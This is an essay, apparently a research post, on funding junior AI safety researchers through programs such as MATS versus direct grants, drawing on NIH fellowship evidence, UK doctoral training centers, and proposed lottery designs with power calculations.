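One view is that programs should receive nearly all the money for junior researchers. A beginner usually benefits from a mentor and colleagues, and grantmakers have little time for small applications. On this view, a funder that directly supported applicants whom programs had rejected would find few successes, because most would achieve little with money alone, and the good ones will eventually get into a program by reapplying or applying elsewhere.

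The other view is that funders should keep letting researchers apply to them directly, both to check the programs' taste and to give people a second chance. If this is right, we would expect programs to reject a fair number of people who would do good work if someone paid them. These people should be especially common among applicants with unusual topics or backgrounds, and a grantmaker with different tastes should be able to identify some of them.

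MATS can only weakly predict how fellows will perform, so some rejected applicants are probably as good as some fellows, which favors the second view. But this doesn't show that a grantmaker could find them, or that they would do well without a mentor. Direct funders are short of time too. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog's general grants program funded 42 of 654 applications, or 6.4%, hardly more than the 5.7% of applicants who got MATS offers for summer 2026. The program turned down some good ideas because it couldn't evaluate them deeply enough.

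Direct grants are a good check on programs only if different people make the decisions, and at present many of the same people do both. Kidd made 38 of Manifund's 146 grants in the latest cycle, and Nanda, who mentors at MATS, made 22, for a combined 41%. Kidd was also one of the three reviewers for grantmaking.ai, and Habryka, who runs Lightcone Commons, is a MATS mentor. They may judge differently when they are not filling a cohort. Kidd's grants include money for a documentary and a musical about AI safety, which MATS would probably not have accepted as research projects. Still, a researcher whose whole approach seems misguided to the people at MATS will have some of them reviewing applications for direct grants too.

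The two routes also depend on some of the same donors. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the value of the leading AI companies fell by 80%, and suspects that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the field's largest donors, have much of their wealth tied to AI. In a crash, individual grants might disappear along with places in programs.

The case for direct grants is strong for small and unusual needs, whichever view of rejected applicants is right. Programs don't provide plane tickets or part-time study, and at BlueDot's average grant size, $1 million pays for more than 300 rapid grants. The disagreement is about full-time support for people whom programs have rejected.

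A funder could test this with the MATS waitlist, which had 63 people on it for summer 2026. It could choose half of them at random, offer each a grant equal to the current stipend of $19,200, and later have reviewers compare the two halves without knowing who got the money. The grants would cost about $600,000. If both halves did about equally well, the money would have made little difference, which would support the first view. If the funded half produced much more good research, programs would be leaving out people worth funding directly. With only about 30 people in each half, one cohort would reveal only a large difference, so the funder would probably have to repeat the test.

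## What happened when other research funders bundled individual awards?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, has funded junior researchers both individually and through programs since 1975. UK research councils moved much of their doctoral funding from individual studentships to block awards and training centers. Neither NIH nor the councils randomly assigned people to individual or program funding, but NIH has records on tens of thousands of researchers, including some it turned down.

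### Two routes at NIH

To get a T32 training grant from NIH, a university proposes a program, which outside scientists review. If the university wins, it gets up to five years of renewable funding and picks the trainees itself. To get an F32 fellowship, a researcher with a new doctorate finds a sponsor and a host institution, writes a research proposal and competes nationally. The F31 is a similar award for doctoral students. NIH normally allows each person three years of postdoctoral support in total, whether it comes from a T32, an F32 or both.

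Both the T32, a bundle, and the F32, an individual grant, come with a senior scientist who supervises the work, whereas an individual grant in AI safety often provides no supervisor. The T32 and F32 differ mainly in who selects the researcher and who writes the proposal.

*The Career Achievements of National Research Service Award Postdoctoral Trainees and Fellows* (Mantovani, Look and Wuerker, 2006) is the closest comparison of the two routes. It covers people whom NIH supported from 1975 to 1992. One of its main measures is success in winning an R01, NIH's standard grant for an independent research project. The publication figures below are for people who finished their doctorates in 1981 or 1982, and the R01 figures are for researchers with a PhD and no medical degree.

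| | F32 fellows | T32 trainees | Had both | Rejected for a fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average publications by 1995 | 14 | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| More than 10 publications | 49% | 44% | 51% | 35% |
| R01 applications that succeeded | 31% | 24% | 28% | – |
| Years from end of support to first R01 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 5.3 | – |

Fellows and trainees published about equally, but fellows did better at winning grants. Among 30,729 former fellows and trainees, fellows had about 1.8 times the odds of applying for an R01 and, among those who applied, about 1.7 times the odds of getting one. Those figures account for degree, field, gender, length of support and the research funding of the host institution. On most grant measures, trainees did no better than people whom NIH had rejected for a fellowship.

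Much of the gap that seems to count against bundling could come from who took each route. Fellows had finished their doctorates faster than trainees before either group received postdoctoral support. They had also chosen to compete for their own grants, so it is not surprising that they did so again later. The rejected applicants had made the same choice, which may be why they kept up with the trainees. The gap is smaller for publications, which depend less on wanting to run a lab, and it disappears for people who finished in 1987 or 1988. By 1995, 19% of those fellows and 20% of those trainees had more than 10 publications.

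Studies of T32 grants alone have the same problem. *Postdoctoral T32 training is correlated with obtaining an academic primarily research faculty position* reports that correlation and argues that training programs are a good investment. In support, it cites evidence that NIH fellowships lead to more research grants, but that evidence appears to concern the F32, which universities don't award. *National Institutes of Health funding to neurosurgery departments, FY2015–FY2025* found that departments with a T32 had many more R01 holders than departments without one. The T32s had mostly gone to departments that were already strong, and after adjustment for each department's earlier funding and number of R01 holders, the ratio between the two groups was only 1.07.

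### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

Regression discontinuity is used to separate the effect of an award from differences between the people who get it and those who don't. Suppose reviewers score applications from 100 (best) to 500 (worst), and the money runs out at 180. Applicants who score 179 and 181 are probably about equally good, but only the first gets an award. If the number of papers applicants later publish drops suddenly at 180, the award is the likely cause.

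The method can also handle some exceptions to the cut-off. Suppose 80% of people just on the winning side get the award, compared with 20% of those just on the losing side, and the first group later publishes 0.6 more papers on average. Being on the winning side raised the chance of an award by 60 percentage points, so the estimated effect of an award is 0.6 papers divided by 0.6, or one paper. Economists call this a fuzzy design, as opposed to a sharp design, which has no exceptions.

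*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) applied the method to NIH postdoctoral fellowship applications from 1980 to 2000. It estimated that a fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. An ordinary regression on the same applications gave about the same estimate.

Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, argue that NIH does not follow a cut-off closely enough for this method. Jacob and Lefgren defined their cut-offs by institute and year, but each NIH institute makes decisions in several rounds a year. Staff also read the applications after reviewers score them, and can pass over one with a good score to fund work that better fits the institute's priorities. From 1996 to 2008, about one in eight applicants got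 a decision that did not match their score.

A fuzzy design can tolerate exceptions to a funding cutoff, so the dispute is about whether the cutoff was clear enough. Heggeness and colleagues thought it wasn't, so they matched winners with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds. In their sample of 14,276 people, 20.4% of the winners later got an R01 or equivalent grant, compared with 12.2% of the others, a gap of 8.2 percentage points. Matching reduced the gap to between 2.6 and 4.6 points, depending on which characteristics they matched. Roughly half to two-thirds of the apparent benefit therefore came from differences between the people rather than from the fellowship.

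Even the smaller estimate is uncertain. When Heggeness and colleagues used a more closely balanced sample and matched on the score alone, the effect fell to one point, which could easily be due to chance. With all their controls, the same sample gave 5.1 points. Matching also can't account for anything staff noticed in an application that isn't in the data. This may not matter much, since Ginther and Heggeness (2020) found in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* that reviewers' scores predicted later success better than staff discretion did. Staff therefore probably weren't spotting many promising applicants whom reviewers had underrated.

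Heggeness and colleagues suggest that writing a proposal early in a career, which T32 trainees don't have to do, may help fellows win grants later. This could explain part of the gap between fellows and trainees, but it can't explain the gap between successful and unsuccessful F32 applicants, because both groups had written proposals.

Unsuccessful applicants often took a job on a mentor's grant or a place on a T32, so the matched estimate shows what an individual fellowship adds compared with whatever they did instead, not compared with no support. Nobody can use NIH's scores to run the same analysis on T32 places, because its reviewers score the university's program and not the people who want to join it.

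### Cost, paperwork and topics at NIH

NIH received about 2,100 F32 applications a year from 1996 to 2008, almost as many as MATS received for its summer 2026 cohort. Each application could involve a review panel, program staff, a budget office and an institute director. A T32 instead needs one review for a group of trainees every few years, though the university then has to recruit and choose them. None of the evaluations above measured how many hours either route takes.

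Individual and bundled awards cost about the same per person. The *F31 Diversity Fellowship Program Evaluation*, from the NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences, covers 706 doctoral fellows from 1991 to 2017. Their individual fellowships cost an average of $40,300 a year each, compared with $43,600 for a trainee on a T32 institutional grant. These figures cover only the awards, so any savings from bundling would have to come from staff and reviewer time.

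Individual awards did not spread the money widely either. NIGMS found that 80% of the fellows in one program meant for underrepresented students were at institutions in the top 5% for NIH funding. An F32 applicant can propose their own topic, which gives them more freedom than a themed training program. But they need a sponsor to host the work, and NIH staff can favor topics that suit their institute.

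### Training centers in the UK

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main UK public funder in those fields, began funding Centres for Doctoral Training in 2009. The council chooses the centers, which then recruit the students. Physics World's *Dismay as cuts hit major UK PhD training programme* describes cohorts of about 15 students in one research area. Students start with courses and may try two short projects before choosing one for their doctorate, so they commit to a topic later than most MATS fellows.

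The centers do reduce the number of decisions the council has to make. *EPSRC Centres for Doctoral Training exercise 2023*, from UKRI, which oversees the UK research councils, announced £479 million for 65 centers that will train more than 4,000 students over nine years. The council makes one decision for about every 60 students. But the process is slow, with 16 months between the call for proposals and the results.

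Each decision also has a large effect on what people study. In 2018 the council supported 115 centers with more than 7,000 students, again about 60 per center. If it drops a center, a research area can lose about 60 funded places at once. Some directors whose centers lost funding told Physics World that nobody had explained why, even though a few had received top marks during selection. An AI safety funder that stopped supporting a specialized program could do similar damage to a small field such as agent foundations.

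The council does check on its centers. *UK research council 'misleading' on quality of doctoral training* (Times Higher Education, 2018) reports that fewer than half achieved a "good" rating in a mid-term review, and that critics accused the council of misrepresenting the results. A funder can therefore keep inspecting programs after letting them choose the students, but inspections only help if the funder reports and acts on what it finds.

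Evidence on the students' later careers is much weaker. Times Higher Education's *Research intelligence* reported that the council had no plans to record what center students published or where they went to work. Twelve years after the first centers opened, UKRI's *Review of EPSRC-funded Doctoral Education* (2021) recommended that the council do more to demonstrate the value and outcomes of a doctorate. The UK's arts and humanities council introduced its own cohort-based doctoral partnerships in 2014. CRAC's *Evaluation Of The AHRC's Doctoral Training Partnership Scheme* (2020) set out to interview their directors and survey students and alumni. Interviews and surveys can show whether people liked the partnerships, but not how the same students would have done with individual studentships.

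The best UK comparison comes from a four-year doctoral program in neuroscience at University College London, which the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, funded in the 1990s. The Trust compared students who joined the program with students who turned down offers and chose ordinary three-year doctorates. Nine years after starting, those in the program had published twice as many papers.

The program had selected both groups, so the result can't simply reflect its ability to pick good students. But people who chose an extra year of training may have been keener on research, and the extra year itself could have led to more papers. The comparison also works only if enough people decline their offers. Times Higher Education reported that too few were likely to turn down the new centers. MATS has the same problem, because at most 18 of the 126 people with offers for summer 2026 turned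 it down.

### What carries over to AI safety

NIH's experience is a good reason to distrust simple comparisons between fellows and rejected applicants. Selection explained half or more of the difference in outcomes between the two groups for the F32, and it could explain as much for any program that tries to pick the most promising people.

The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI safety programs, because the awards studied were longer. An F32 can last up to three years and a UK doctorate takes three or four, while the main MATS program lasts twelve weeks. Among the 1981-82 doctorates in the study by Mantovani and colleagues, people with nine months or less of NIH support averaged 7 publications, compared with 15 for those with 25 to 36 months. But some people may have left early because they found a job, and among those who applied for R01s, the people with the shortest support won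 slightly more of them. A MATS fellow with a one-year extension gets about 15 months in total, which is closer to the length of a short NIH award than twelve weeks is.

The outcomes differ too. Winning an R01 shows that a scientist has become independent in publicly funded research, so by that measure someone who does excellent work at a company counts as a failure. The measure would suit MATS poorly, because many of its mentors work at companies and many of its fellows hope to work at one.

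NIH's unsuccessful applicants also had more alternative sources of funding than AI safety applicants do. Thousands of laboratories had grants that could pay them, and foundations offered their own fellowships. AI safety depends on a few large funders, so a rejected applicant may find no other funding for the same work, which would make a place in a program more valuable. But many rejected applicants could take a well-paid software job and return to the field later.

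In the NIH data, people who had both a traineeship and a fellowship did almost as well on most grant measures as those with only a fellowship. A program can be a first step toward an individual award, as MATS was for the scholars who later got money from the Long-Term Future Fund. The NIH figures don't show that the traineeship helped, because this group includes only trainees who went on to win a fellowship.

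### A test MATS could run

If MATS followed the 126 people who got offers for summer 2026 and the 63 on the waitlist, the comparison would have the same flaw as the raw NIH figures, because mentors preferred the people who got offers.

A regression discontinuity would not work well either, because the central score doesn't determine who gets a place and the mentors' separate rankings have no common cut-off.

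A lottery would solve this. Mentors could reserve places for the applicants they clearly prefer and let MATS draw lots among those they consider about equally good. For example, MATS could have given places to 66 of the 189 people in those two groups and filled the other 60 by lottery from the remaining 123. Mentors might object to leaving almost half the places to chance, but if applications and rankings predict performance as weakly as they seem to, the cohort would be only slightly weaker.

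Suppose MATS follows 60 people who won a place and 60 who narrowly missed one, and 75% of the first group and 60% of the second are still in the field two years later. The standard error measures how much the gap between two such groups would typically vary by chance:

standard error = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 60 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 60) ≈ 0.084

The gap of 15 percentage points is about 1.8 standard errors, short of the 2 that researchers usually want. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to 32 points, so the program might have had no effect or a very large one.

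With three such cohorts, each group would have 180 people. The same gap would be about 3.1 standard errors, with an interval from about 5 to 25 points. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so it could recruit enough people within one, although the results would take longer.

A smaller effect would be much harder to detect. If the true rates were 75% and 70%, a gap close to the larger NIH estimate, MATS would need about 1,250 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, which would take 21 cohorts, or seven years of lotteries. Several programs could run lotteries together to reach that number sooner, or reviewers could grade each person's later research, which might reveal differences that a yes-or-no measure of retention would miss.

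Some people who lose the draw may get into MATS later, since about a quarter of applicants had applied before. The analysis should keep them in their original group, because dropping them would remove some of that group's best people. But keeping them makes the program's effect look smaller. If a third of the people who lost the draw later got a place and benefited just as much, the expected gap would shrink from 15 points to 10, which is only about 2.1 standard errors with three cohorts.

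MATS would also need to find out what happened to everyone, including rejected applicants who have no reason to answer its emails. The NIH studies could follow rejected applicants because NIH held records of their later grant applications. MATS could ask applicants in advance for permission to look up their jobs and publications, and use the same method for those it accepted and those it rejected.

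### Adding direct grants to the test

This lottery would measure the value of the whole package that comes with a place at MATS, but it would not show whether bundling is better than individual grants, because the people who lost the draw would get neither a place nor a grant.

Comparing program places with direct grants would require giving grants to some of the people who lose the first draw. A second draw could do this by giving half the waitlist a grant equal to the stipend, as suggested earlier. A cohort would then have 60 people with places, about 31 with grants and 32 with neither. If the people with places did better than those with grants, the mentor and the rest of the package would probably be the reason. If the two groups did equally well, a funder could save a lot of money by paying stipends alone.

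This comparison would take longer because the group with grants is small. Even if the gap between places and grants were also 15 points, reaching 3.1 standard errors would take about five cohorts. The gap would probably be smaller, since the people with grants could at least work full-time.

The size of the grant also matters. A $19,200 grant would test whether the package adds anything to the stipend. To compare the two routes at equal cost, the funder would have to give each person what a program place costs, roughly $57,000 to $81,000 by the earlier estimate, and let them buy their own computing or supervision. Thirty-one such grants would cost $1.8 million to $2.5 million per cohort.

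Even then, mentors at MATS would have chosen everyone in the test. Bundling also changes who selects recipients, and the NIH comparison suggests that this can matter as much as the support itself. To test that too, a funder could randomly split willing applicants into two halves before anyone reviewed them. MATS would select from one half and grantmakers from the other, each with the same budget. Independent reviewers would later judge the work of everyone in both halves, including those who got nothing.
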